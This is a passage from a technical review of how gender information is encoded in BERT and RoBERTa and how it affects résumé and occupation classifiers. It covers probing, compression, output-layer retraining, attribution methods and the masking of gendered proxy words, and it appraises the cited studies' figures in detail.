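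The ceiling is the least useful part of the theory for BERT, because Hai and Li's estimates of curvature are too rough to yield one for a real language model. On artificial spheres with noise in every direction, even a method that used the exact distances along the surface scored 0.934, compared with 0.933 for a linear probe. Switching to a nonlinear probe may therefore recover very little of what a linear probe misses because of curvature.

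**Sample size.** If a probe is only guessing, its AUC on n test texts, half of them about women, has a standard error of about 1/√(3n). That is 3.3 points for 300 texts. To detect a real effect reliably, a researcher needs roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3·(AUC_max − ½)²)

test texts. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. If 10% of the texts contain an unmistakable cue, about 230 test texts are enough. If the cues in those 10% are faint, with s = 1, it takes about 2,700.

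Hai and Li also give a shortcut for the smallest detectable share of texts with cues:

α* ≈ 2.05·(z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

The shortcut holds only when the probe's expected advantage over guessing is small and comes from weak separation. With BERT's separation of 13.27 and 300 test texts, the shortcut gives 2.2% and the full formula gives 8.7%. A researcher who relied on the shortcut could mistake an underpowered test for evidence that gender was absent.

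These figures assume the best possible probe and count only test texts. On artificial data, trained probes needed cues in 2 to 2.5 times as many texts as the theory requires. For gender in BERT, doubling the number of training texts narrowed the gap between training and test AUC by only about 6%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, each doubling narrowed it by roughly 18% to 23% in Hai and Li's tests. This is a good reason to tune the penalty before collecting more data.

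The theory also assumes that texts without an explicit gender cue contain no information about gender, which is false for texts that mention occupations. Hai and Li trained a gender probe on BERT vectors for sentences with words such as "man" and "woman", then applied it to sentences that mentioned a profession but not gender. The probe ranked female-dominated professions above male-dominated ones with an AUC of 0.818.

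A probe trained directly on the profession sentences to predict which gender dominates the profession scored 1.000. However, it may have learned only which professions belonged to which group, because the set covered just 16 professions and the same profession could appear in both training and test sentences with different wording. The probe that scored 0.818 gives better evidence that BERT itself associates professions with genders. Its training sentences paired each profession equally often with words for women and for men, so it could not have learned from them which gender dominates which profession.

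## Gender in models fine-tuned to predict occupation

Gender can help a model predict occupation, since most of the nurses in *Bias in Bios* are women and most of the surgeons are men. Yet when Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations, gender became harder to extract from its hidden states. In the résumé scorers trained on biased scores, gender became more prominent. The labels probably explain much of this contrast, but the researchers also trained different sets of weights and looked for gender in different places.

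### Gender and occupation in fine-tuned RoBERTa

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned ten RoBERTa models on each of four versions of the biographies, then ran a linear probe on the last layer's vector for the first token. Every occupation in their test set had equal numbers of women and men, so the probe could not succeed by recognising occupations alone. A plain code uses 1,000 bits for 1,000 balanced labels, so dividing 1,000 by the compression gives the approximate number of bits needed with the probe's help.

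| Encoder | Compression | Standard deviation across seeds | Bits per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 10.12 | – | 99 |
| Random weights | 5.61 | – | 178 |
| Fine-tuned on original texts | 4.12 | 1.24 | 243 |
| Fine-tuned on oversampled texts | 8.52 | 2.35 | 117 |
| Fine-tuned on subsampled texts | 3.57 | 1.52 | 280 |
| Fine-tuned on scrubbed texts | 1.70 | 0.14 | 588 |

Fine-tuning on the original biographies increased the length of the code for gender from 99 bits to 243, more than the 178 bits for an encoder with random weights. Gender information still remained, since the code was only a quarter as long as the uncompressed code and a probe predicted gender correctly 90.7% of the time.

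Fine-tuning made occupation somewhat easier to extract, while gender became much harder to extract. A linear output layer on the frozen pre-trained encoder, which amounts to an occupation probe, predicted occupation correctly 82.4% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 86.1%.

How useful gender is for predicting occupation cannot explain all the differences in the table. Subsampling and oversampling both leave equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, so gender alone does not help to predict occupation. Yet compression was 3.57 with subsampling and 8.52 with oversampling. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeated examples of an underrepresented group encourage a model to learn correlations with gender. Repetition may also let the encoder memorise individual biographies, which would make it less likely to discard personal details. Their experiments do not test either explanation.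 Compression differs too little between the subsampled and original texts, given the variation between seeds, to show that subsampling had any effect.

The result for scrubbing is harder to interpret. The paper compares a probe accuracy of 68.8% after scrubbing with 90.7% on the "original, non-scrubbed data", which suggests that the probe for the scrubbed models also received scrubbed texts. If so, part of the drop in compression comes from the missing pronouns rather than from a change in the encoder.

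The accuracy and compression figures for scrubbing are also hard to reconcile. A well-calibrated probe that is right 68.8% of the time needs at least 624 bits per 1,000 labels, even if it is certain about some people and guesses for the rest, but a compression of 1.70 implies 588 bits. The accuracy may come from a different seed or a different set of texts. The bit counts are more reliable for ranking the models than as exact values.

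In *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned both encoders on biographies without explicit gender words and trained two-layer probes on the resulting vectors. Balanced accuracy for gender was 67.3% with BERT and 66.2% with RoBERTa, close to the 68.8% above. But they do not report balancing gender within occupations, and on the unaltered dataset a guess based on occupation alone is right 62.7% of the time. Most of their probes' advantage over chance could therefore come from occupation. Occupation cannot explain the 68.8%, because Orgad and colleagues used a balanced test set.

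### Retraining the output layer

A model's predictions can look fair because the encoder lacks gender information or because the output layer doesn't use it. To distinguish these cases, Orgad and colleagues froze each fine-tuned encoder, discarded its output layer and trained a new one on the original, unbalanced biographies, with ten seeds per encoder. The new output layer could produce unequal results again only if the encoder still contained the information behind them.

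They summarised the true-positive-rate gaps in two ways. One is the correlation, across occupations, between the gap and the share of women. A value near 1 means the gap favours women most in the occupations where women are most common. The other is the sum of the absolute gaps, which is shown in the table below divided by 28, the number of occupations.

| Encoder's training texts | Correlation, before retraining | Correlation, after | Average gap, before | Average gap, after |
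|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.78 | 8.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Oversampled | 0.73 | 0.81 | 7.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Subsampled | 0.32 | 0.70 | 5.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Scrubbed | 0.70 | 0.71 | 7.2 points | 7.1 points |

Subsampling appeared to work well before retraining, when the correlation was 0.32 instead of 0.76. Retraining raised it to 0.70, compared with 0.78 for the encoders trained on the original texts. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. The original output layer had learned not to rely on gender, but the encoder still contained enough information about gender for a new output layer to rely on it. This matters because developers often add their own classifier to an encoder that someone else has fine-tuned.

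After retraining, the four kinds of encoder were in the same order by average gap as by compression. The oversampled encoders had the highest compression and the largest gaps, and the scrubbed encoders had the lowest compression and the smallest gaps. Before retraining, the subsampled models had the smallest gaps by far, although gender was much easier to extract from them than from the scrubbed models.

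The 5.7 points left after subsampling may contain little systematic bias. If a test set has 50 women and 50 men from an occupation and the model correctly classifies 80% of each on average, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 6 points. Larger occupations have less noise, but the sum weights every occupation equally.

Another experiment trained only an output layer on top of a frozen pre-trained RoBERTa. When the layer was trained on the original texts, the correlation between the gender gaps and the share of women in each occupation was 0.84. Training it on subsampled texts cut the correlation to 0.16 and slightly raised accuracy on the balanced test set, from 82.4% to 83.1%. The hidden states were identical in both cases, with a compression of 10.12. So gender information can be very easy to extract from a model whose gaps are almost unrelated to the share of women in each occupation.

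How well compression predicts unequal outcomes therefore depends on the output layer. Orgad and colleagues fitted a straight line between compression and each outcome measure and reported R², the share of variance that the line explains.

| Outcome measure | R² before retraining | R² after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of true-positive-rate gap with share of women | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Sum of true-positive-rate gaps | 0.05 | 0.45 |
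| Sum of false-positive-rate gaps | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Independence | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Separation | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Sufficiency | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Independence compares the predictions for each gender with those for everyone, and separation does the same among people with the same true occupation. Sufficiency measures whether a predicted occupation is equally reliable for women and men. Eight of the nine measures in the full results became more closely related to compression after retraining. An R² of 0.45 corresponds to a correlation of 0.67.

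These relationships are weaker evidence than they look, because the models fall into four groups by training method and much of the R² may reflect differences between the groups. Among models trained the same way, those with higher compression may not have larger gaps. When Orgad and colleagues repeated the work with DeBERTa, a related encoder, the highest R² after retraining was only 0.25.

The paper gives two conflicting sufficiency figures for the subsampled models after retraining. The main table lists 1.32, almost unchanged from 1.22 before retraining. The full results list 8.37, which fits the paper's statement that bias returned in every model.

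The paper also tested an older measure of whether a model's vectors place career words closer to male names and family words closer to female names. This measure did not distinguish the four kinds of occupation model and explained less than 8% of the variance in any outcome.

### Gender across the layers

Orgad and colleagues probed only the last layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed every layer of BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base, before and after five passes of fine-tuning on the same occupation task.

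Before fine-tuning, compression rose near the top to 23.47 in BERT-base and 23.08 in BERT-large. The two models differed near the input, where BERT-large already had high compression and BERT-base had almost none. RoBERTa-base had lower values than either. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar attribute this to its architecture, but RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, so a difference in pre-training is a likelier reason. The choice of vector may also matter, but Zakizadeh and Pilehvar do not specify whether the probes received the first token's vector or an average. They also do not specify whether the probing texts had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. For these reasons, their 23.47 for BERT-base should not be compared with the 10.12 that Orgad and colleagues found for RoBERTa.

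*Is She Even Relevant?* showed that gender information builds up gradually during pre-training. The study used checkpoints of a Dutch BERT trained from scratch on 508 books (about 26 million words), with no occupation task. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained a classifier on gendered words, such as the Dutch for "man" and "woman", and tested it on words it had not seen. Accuracy began near 50%, passed 68% by the end of the second epoch, and later levelled off above 92%.

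The Dutch classifier's 50% at the start is compatible with the result for RoBERTa with random weights, where a probe extracted gender easily, because the tests differ. A probe on biographies can learn to recognise "she" in the training texts, and the same word appears in the test texts. The Dutch classifier was tested on new words, so it could succeed only if the model had learned that different female words have something in common.

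The researchers then used the classifier on professions in short sentences, such as the Dutch for "She is a plumber". The classifier's prediction for the profession matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype but only 43.7% of those that went against it. When a woman had a stereotypically male profession and the noun had no feminine ending, the figure was 9%. The vector for a profession can therefore reflect the typical gender of people in that job even when the subject's gender is different. If the same is true of English encoders, a gender probe applied to the vector for "surgeon" may mostly detect a stereotype. This problem affects whole-text vectors less because they also draw on the pronouns.

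Fine-tuning on occupations reversed the rise in compression near the top. Compression fell substantially in all three models that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested, most of all in the final layers. It often fell below the random baseline, a model that started from random weights and then went through the same occupation training. After equal training on occupations, gender was therefore often harder to extract from a model with pre-training than from one without it. Orgad and colleagues also found lower compression after fine-tuning, though they compared their models with an encoder that had no training at all.

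Hai and Li warn that a linear probe can miss gender information, so a model may still contain it even when the score is below either baseline. Fine-tuned layers may keep the same information in a form that a linear probe needs more examples to learn. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar publish their fine-tuned results only as curves, so it is also hard to tell how far below the baseline the values fell.

### Whether the remaining bias sits in the output layer

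Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer from this drop that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may originate in the classification head (the output layer). They did not retrain any output layers, but Orgad and colleagues' experiments can test the idea.

Changing the output layer's training texts affected the average true-positive-rate gap more than changing the encoder did. On the frozen pre-trained RoBERTa, subsampling those texts cut the gap from 11.0 points to 5.8. When the output layer was retrained on the original biographies, the gap ranged from 7.1 points with the scrubbed encoders to 9.3 with the oversampled ones. If the bias came only from the output layer, the gap would have been about the same for every encoder.

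*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) also found that the encoder affects gendered correlations in a fine-tuned model. It tracked these correlations in BERT's outputs during fine-tuning on a sentence-similarity task. They were low at first, when BERT was a frozen feature extractor, and grew once all the layers were training. This growth alone is weak evidence, because accuracy was also low at first and the output layer had not yet learned the task. But encoders whose pre-training included steps to reduce gendered correlations showed lower correlations than the public BERT throughout fine-tuning, even though the task data was the same.

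The inference is therefore about half right. The output layer seems to influence the gaps more than the encoder does, and it takes less compute to retrain. But it can only use the information the encoder provides, and some encoders provide more usable gender information than others, so the encoder still needs checking even when compression drops.

### Occupation labels and biased scores

Gender helps an occupation model only when the rest of the text leaves some doubt. Suppose a biography mentions a hospital and is equally likely to describe a nurse or a surgeon. In *Bias in Bios*, 90% of nurses and 14.6% of surgeons are women, so learning that the subject is a woman raises the probability of "nurse" from 50% to 86%. If the biography also describes operations she has performed, knowing her gender helps much less. Most biographies contain clues of this kind, since the fine-tuned models are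 right 86% of the time.

Predicting a biased score differs from predicting occupation. Peña and colleagues lowered women's scores with a penalty that depended on gender itself, so no description of a candidate's work or education can replace gender in predicting those scores.

This explains why training on occupation labels does little to preserve gender information, but not why gender becomes harder to extract, since the training does not directly reward removing it. Gender probably becomes harder to extract because fine-tuning moves the vectors for biographies from the same occupation closer together, so differences between two nurses, including their gender, take up less of each vector. Masoudian and colleagues deliberately strengthened this effect by penalizing the distance between each vector and the average for its occupation. They trained adapters, which are small added layers, and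 left the encoder's own weights fixed. Balanced accuracy for gender fell from 67.0% to 59.2% with BERT and from 67.3% to 55.6% with RoBERTa, although the training used no gender labels.

The most direct evidence that labels affect what an encoder keeps comes from recurrent networks, an older type. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small recurrent networks on tweets, without pre-training. One task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. In the balanced version, half the tweets with each answer were by women and half were by men. In the skewed version, one gender wrote 80% of the tweets with one answer, and the other gender wrote 80% of the tweets with the other answer. They trained and tested the gender probe on balanced tweets in both cases, so it could not infer gender from the answer to the main task.

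| Main task | Attribute probed | Probe accuracy, balanced training data | Probe accuracy, skewed training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of another user | Gender | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mention of another user | Age | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Mention of another user | Race | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 73.5% |

A network trained directly to predict gender reached only 67.7%, so the rise from 60.1% to 64.0% is about half of the possible increase. The change for age is too small to distinguish from chance. The race labels were inferred from dialect and location, not reported by the writers. Still, the pattern supports the idea that an encoder keeps more information about an attribute when it helps predict the labels.

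Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa for coreference resolution, which involves working out whom a pronoun refers to. Gender is often useful for this task, because "she" is unlikely to refer to a man. Fine-tuning on occupations had lowered gender compression, but fine-tuning on coreference resolution raised it from 0.96 to 1.98, which shows that fine-tuning can also make gender easier to extract. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts reduced it to 1.50. These values are not on the same scale as those for biographies, because the probe in this experiment predicted the stereotypical gender of profession words, with the pronouns masked.

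The résumé scorers fit this pattern. Peña and colleagues found that when the scores were biased, gender replaced job sector as the main division in their scorer's first trained layer. Their results still cannot be compared directly with those for occupation models.

| Study | Training target | Encoder | Where the study looked for gender | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Occupation | Fine-tuned | First token's vector, last layer | Compression |
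| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | Occupation | Fine-tuned | Every layer | Compression |
| Masoudian and colleagues | Occupation, scrubbed texts | Fine-tuned or with adapters | Text vector | Balanced accuracy |
| Peña and colleagues | Blind or biased score | Frozen | New layer of 300 units | t-SNE map |

The most important difference is that the encoder was frozen, so the résumé experiment cannot show how biased scores would affect BERT itself. The layers also differ, since the 300 units process a finished text vector, while a BERT layer helps produce one. Unlike compression, a t-SNE map does not measure how easily a probe can extract gender.

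Studies that use similar measures are also hard to compare. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used frozen encoders and scrubbed biographies from FairCVdb, and their gender classifiers were right 77.4% of the time with BERT and 76.8% with RoBERTa. These figures are about ten percentage points higher than Masoudian and colleagues' figures for fine-tuned encoders. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies used different sets of occupations and different classifiers, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also gave their classifiers the candidates' structured data.

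No published study appears to have fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa end to end on biased scores and then probed every layer for both gender and occupation. Even the 2026 work on FairCVdb kept its encoders frozen. Such a study could fine-tune three copies of the same pre-trained encoder on the same biographies, one to predict blind scores, one biased scores and one occupations. If the explanation above is right, gender should remain much easier to extract after training on biased scores than after training on the other two targets, at least in the last layers. It need not become easier to extract than before fine-tuning, because it is already very easy to extract from pre-trained encoders when the texts contain pronouns. Biased scores might only prevent the usual decline. Scrubbed texts would leave more room for an increase, so they would better test whether biased scores can strengthen an encoder's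 representation of gender.

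## Finding and masking the words that reveal gender

If a probe can predict gender from scrubbed biographies, the remaining text must still contain clues to it. Researchers can identify the words responsible, mask them and retrain the model to see whether it still treats women and men differently. Masking works best for words that have little to do with the job, such as "husband". It is harder to apply to words such as "engineering", because they may be more common in men's biographies but also describe what a candidate can do.

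### Proxy words in scrubbed biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched for such words in 2019, using a recurrent neural network instead of BERT. Their network gives each token in a biography an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. It represents the biography as the weighted sum of its tokens' hidden states. For a passage about Bill Gates, "software" and "architect" had very large weights, and the network predicted "software engineer".

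They first added up the weight that the network predicting gender from scrubbed biographies gave each word across the test texts. Across repeated runs, the words with the highest totals included "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", in that order. A word's total depends on how common it is as well as how much weight it receives, so a rare word could reveal gender almost perfectly and still rank low.

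A word that predicts gender doesn't necessarily affect predictions of occupation, so De-Arteaga and colleagues compared two occupation models, one trained on the original biographies and one on scrubbed ones. If "women" substitutes for the missing pronouns, its weight should be higher in the second model. It was higher for every occupation, and the other candidate words showed a similar pattern, though the shift was smaller for "husband".

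Part of this increase may occur only because the weights add up to a fixed total. If the name and pronouns in a biography have 20% of that total, deleting them raises the weight of each remaining word by a quarter, even if the network treats those words as before. A comparison with words unrelated to gender, such as "graduated", would show how much of the increase is specific to proxies, but the paper does not report one.

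The researchers also gave unscrubbed biographies to the model trained on scrubbed ones. It put far more weight on "she" than the other model did, although "she" had never appeared in the biographies it was trained on. They attribute this to the model's pre-trained word vectors, which already relate "she" to other words. A developer who scrubs the training texts therefore needs to scrub incoming résumés as well.

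Scrubbing reduced the gaps between women and men with little change in the occupation models' accuracy, but some gaps remained very large. Across occupations, the correlation between the true-positive-rate gap and the share of women fell from 0.82 to 0.74 for the recurrent network, from 0.85 to 0.74 for a classifier based on which words appear, and from 0.86 to 0.71 for one based on averaged word vectors. The recurrent network also gave some weight to the word "women" in occupations with almost no gap, so a model can use a gendered word without producing unequal results.

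### Integrated Gradients

Attention weights are harder to interpret in BERT because each of its twelve layers has twelve sets of them, and information also passes between layers without going through attention. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raise a similar objection for recurrent networks, where a token can also influence the output through the network's memory. Their method, Integrated Gradients, measures how much each part of the input contributes to the output.

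A simpler method would use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method attributes none of the output to x, even though x alone raised it from 0 to 1. Similarly, in a biography with five pronouns, four may make the subject's gender so obvious that slightly changing the fifth has almost no effect.

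Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, which represents the absence of information, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full change.

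A calculation with two words shows how the method divides credit. Suppose a biased scorer's input records whether a text contains "husband" (x₁) and "accountant" (x₂), with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and its score is

F = 0.50 − 0.06x₁ + 0.20x₂ − 0.04x₁x₂

The baseline, with neither word, scores 0.50. A text with both scores 0.60. Along the path, x₁ and x₂ both equal α.

| Word | Gradient at α | Average from α = 0 to 1 | Attribution |
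|---|---|---|---|
| husband | −0.06 − 0.04α | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| accountant | 0.20 − 0.04α | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The attributions add up to 0.10, exactly the difference between the two scores. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. The last term of the formula, which makes "husband" lower the score more for an accountant, is split equally between the two words. The gradients at the input alone are −0.10 and 0.16, which add up to only 0.06.

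In BERT, each token enters as 768 numbers, so a token's attribution is the sum of 768 such terms. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. If the attributions don't add up to the change in the output, as completeness requires, the calculation needs more points.

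### The words behind a biased score

Peña and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the BERT and RoBERTa scorers they had trained on biased scores. Their baseline was a text of only padding tokens, with every competency set to zero. They picked the 20 tokens with the most influence on each résumé's score, then counted how often each token was picked in each of eight groups, one for each combination of gender and sector. The 30 tokens picked most often in each group formed its list.

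Peña and colleagues left out stop words (very common words such as "the"), along with adverbs and verbs that carried little meaning. Standard stop-word lists often include "she" and "her", so anyone repeating the method should check that the filter keeps pronouns. Their own filter presumably did, since they report finding the gender words that De-Arteaga and colleagues had scrubbed.

The lists also contained words about each sector, as they should, because sector affects the score. Other words appeared only in one gender's list:

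- "children" for women in education, with both encoders
- "husband" for women in education, with BERT
- "family" for women in healthcare with BERT, and for women in administration and law with RoBERTa
- "psychology" and "health" for women in education
- "technology", "engineering" and "economics" for men in education

These words are linked to gender in different ways, which affects what a model loses if they are masked.

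| Word | Link to gender | Possible loss from masking |
|---|---|---|
| she, her | States the subject's gender | Almost none |
| husband | States a spouse's gender, from which a model can guess the subject's | Almost none |
| children, family | More prominent in women's texts | Sometimes part of the job |
| psychology, engineering | Women and men may work in different fields | The candidate's field |

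Peña and colleagues interpret "children" and "family" as signs of a stereotype that casts women as caregivers. But the education sector combines teachers with professors, and teachers are more likely to write about children. If more of the women in this sector are teachers, "children" would appear in their list for that reason alone. "Family" could come from "family medicine" or "family law". The lists show only which words influenced the scores, so checking these explanations would require reading the sentences that contain them.

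### Testing the method on planted words

A method for finding influential words is useful only if it finds the words that the model relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested this by adding new tokens to three datasets of film reviews and online comments, so that one token, or a pair of them, determined the label of some texts. BERT models trained on the altered data were almost always right on test texts with the added tokens, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. The models trained on the altered data must therefore have relied on the added tokens, so a good method should rank those tokens first.

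Integrated Gradients often failed this test with BERT, and the baseline made a large difference. With padding tokens as the baseline, as in the résumé study, 10% to 81% of the top-ranked tokens were planted ones, depending on the dataset and shortcut type. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline improved most results. Increasing the number of points along the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

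One of the simplest methods worked best for BERT. It takes the gradient of the output with respect to a token's 768 numbers and ranks tokens by the gradient's length. In seven of nine tests, at least 99% of its top-ranked tokens were planted ones, and the lowest share in any test was 87%. The method doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the score, so a researcher could use it to find the words and Integrated Gradients to estimate the direction. Bastings and colleagues ran each test on a single trained model and tested classifiers rather than scorers with a frozen encoder.

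Peña and colleagues' method is less prone to this weakness because they kept 20 tokens per résumé and combined results across many résumés. Their lists could still have missed rarer proxies, such as the name of a particular women's college.

Other automatic searches also recover known gender words. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) applied its search to a classifier that distinguishes surgeons from physicians. Earlier researchers had listed twelve gender words that this classifier should ignore. Six of the search's top ten tokens were on that list, and the top 50 included nine of the twelve.

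### Retraining on masked biographies

Peña and colleagues replaced the names and the gendered words they had found with the encoder's mask token. They then retrained both scorers on the same biased scores. The table shows the results before and after masking.

| Measure | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Women on shortlist of 500 | 30.6% → 49.2% | 33.0% → 51.0% |
| Divergence between men's and women's scores | 0.310 → 0.027 | 0.339 → 0.017 |
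| Recall, women | 54.8% → 76.4% | 56.0% → 74.4% |
| Recall, men | 87.6% → 74.4% | 83.6% → 71.6% |
| Recall, all | 71.2% → 75.4% | 69.8% → 73.0% |

With BERT, the shortlist included 54 more of the deserving women and 33 fewer of the deserving men. An employer would therefore get a fairer and better shortlist, although the scorer was trained on scores that penalised women.

The paper describes these shortlists as even more balanced than those of the scorers trained on blind scores, but the difference is too small to matter. With BERT, the masked list has 246 women and the blind-score list has 257, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Masking may not have removed the bias completely, because with BERT the divergence between men's and women's scores is still about three times as large as after training on blind scores.

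Recall was also two to three points lower than for the scorers trained on blind scores. Masking may have removed useful information about the candidates' sectors, or the penalty may have made the training scores less reliable. If a scorer cannot identify women, the penalty acts as random error, because two equally qualified people with similar texts have different target scores. Training on masked biographies with blind scores would distinguish between these explanations, but Peña and colleagues did not report this test.

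The paper also gives only examples of the masked words, not a complete list, so it is unclear exactly how much text they masked and whether this included fields such as "engineering". They chose the words on a validation set and also reported the shortlists from a validation set. If both used the same profiles, the masking was partly fitted to the texts used to evaluate it and might work slightly less well on new résumés.

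### Gender that survives scrubbing

A biography can still reveal gender even when the shortlist is balanced. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained gender classifiers and scorers with biased target scores on both the original and the scrubbed biographies. They measured recall as the number of the top 100 candidates by blind score who also appeared in each scorer's top 100.

| Measure | BERT, original | BERT, scrubbed | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, scrubbed |
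|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of gender classifier | 99.0% | 77.4% | 96.9% | 76.8% |
| Recall, men | 91.8% | 81.6% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Recall, women | 39.2% | 66.7% | 35.3% | 66.7% |
| Recall gap | 52.6 points | 15.0 points | 54.5 points | 12.9 points |

Scrubbing removed most of the recall gap, but the classifier could still identify gender about three times out of four.

The remaining gaps are uncertain because they depend on few people. The recall figures are consistent with a group of 51 women and 49 men. With BERT and scrubbed texts, the scorer found 34 of those women and 40 of those men, a gap of about 15 percentage points with a standard error of almost nine. Women's recall was lower than men's with all nine text encoders in the study, which makes a real difference more likely, but the nine results are not independent because they come from the same candidates.

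The gender classifiers also received the candidates' competencies. The preprint lists seven, while the published version of Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's paper lists twelve. If the classifiers used the early set of twelve, which included two linked to gender, some of the 77.4% could come from the competencies. Differences in occupation within each sector could also explain part of it.

Most of the gender information left in the scrubbed biographies seems to be in the choice of words, and only a little in how they combine. A classifier predicted gender from these biographies with 75.7% accuracy using GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. With BERT, accuracy was less than two points higher.

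Isley and colleagues scrubbed their master's applications much more thoroughly. They used language models to rewrite the documents in gender-neutral terms, for example by replacing "he" with "they". A regression on the vectors of the rewritten documents still predicted gender with an AUC of 81.3% (±2.6 points), down from 99.6%.

Their result also shows a weakness of testing a model by swapping gender cues. This kind of rewriting turns the male and female versions of an application into the same text, so they get the same score and the measured bias is zero. But the model can still have learned to give lower scores to texts that resemble women's in other ways, which an auditor who swaps only names and pronouns would miss.

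### An equal shortlist and a successful probe

These results differ partly because they come from different studies. Peña and colleagues masked words such as "children" that ordinary scrubbing may leave in place, so gender may have been harder to predict from their texts than from the scrubbed ones. They did not run a probe on their masked biographies to check this.

A shortlist can be nearly equal even when a probe identifies gender correctly 77% of the time, because weak cues pass on only part of the penalty. Suppose every scrubbed biography points to one gender with 77% confidence and is right 77% of the time. The average probability of being a woman is then 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646 for women and 0.354 for men, so the gap between equally qualified women and men is only 29% of the original penalty.

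A few obvious words left in the text can do more harm than faint cues spread across every biography, even if the probe's accuracy is the same. If 54% of the biographies had an unmistakable cue and the rest had none, a probe would also be right 77% of the time (54% plus half of the remaining 46%), but the scorer would pass on 54% of the penalty.

For BERT, training on biased instead of blind scores lowered the share of women on the shortlist by 21 percentage points. If the effect is roughly proportional to the penalty, 29% of the penalty would lower the share by about six points. Chance can move the share by about four points on a list of 500, so much of the remaining bias could easily go unnoticed in a single shortlist. Comparing the scores of equally qualified women and men across all 4,800 held-out profiles would be a more sensitive test.

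### What masking costs

Deleting pronouns removes almost no useful information, but the next most revealing words often describe the job. The master's thesis *Invisible Signals* sorted words from more than 900 real résumés into groups, such as occupations, skills and places, and trained classifiers with different groups included or removed (Buyreu Real, 2025). Words about occupations were the main predictors of gender. Some, such as "waitress", state gender directly, but masking the whole group would remove much of what an employer wants to know.

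Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured the trade-off on a much larger scale, starting with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms who had reported their own gender. To keep differences in qualifications from revealing gender, they paired each man with a woman who had the same degree and field, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. This left 348,000 résumés.

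The researchers removed names, hobbies and a list of gendered words from the résumés, then trained BigBird, a relative of BERT designed for long texts, to predict gender. Next, they ranked the remaining words by their effect on the prediction and removed more and more of them from the test résumés.

| Additional words removed | AUC for gender |
|---|---|
| none | 82% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 76% |
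| 10,000 | 72% |
| 20,000 | 64% |
| 40,000 | 54% |

A second model predicted which applicants the firms had called back. Its performance held up until the AUC for gender had fallen to about 70%, then declined. The model was useless for screening by the time gender was almost impossible to predict.

The words most predictive of men included "scout", "forklift" and "sergeant", and those most predictive of women included "ballet", "receptionist" and "preschool". Masking "ballet" would rarely hurt an application to a technology firm, but masking "receptionist" would remove work experience. The list for men also included "his", because Parasurama and Sedoc had put "he", "him", "she" and "her" on their list of gender words but left out "his". Even a careful list can miss an obvious word, so an attribution method is worth running after scrubbing as well as before.

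Neither curve shows the exact effect of masking, because the researchers did not retrain the models after removing words. A new gender classifier might have found other cues in the shortened résumés, so the AUCs probably understate how much gender information was left. A new screening model might also have made better use of the remaining words, so the measured loss of performance is probably too large. Callbacks are also an imperfect standard. If recruiters favoured men, a model that could no longer identify men would predict callbacks less accurately, even if it assessed applicants better.

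The synthetic résumés of FairCVdb probably understate how much useful information masking would remove in practice, because their blind scores depend on a candidate's sector but not on the specialism. Masking "engineering" in a professor's biography has little effect on the scoring as long as other words show that the person works in education, but a university hiring an engineering lecturer would lose essential information.

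An alternative is to choose what to keep instead of what to mask. With help from admissions staff, Isley and colleagues defined 396 criteria relevant to the master's programme and used language models to score every application on them. A model trained on these criterion scores and biased labels predicted the true scores more accurately than one trained on the full text vectors. The criteria still predicted gender with an AUC of 61.7%, but far less well than the redacted documents did. This approach takes considerable time and expertise, and biased labels can still lead a model to give a legitimate criterion too little weight. If more women than men have done public service, for example, a model trained on labels biased against women can learn to undervalue it.

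## Testing whether predictions depend on the gender information

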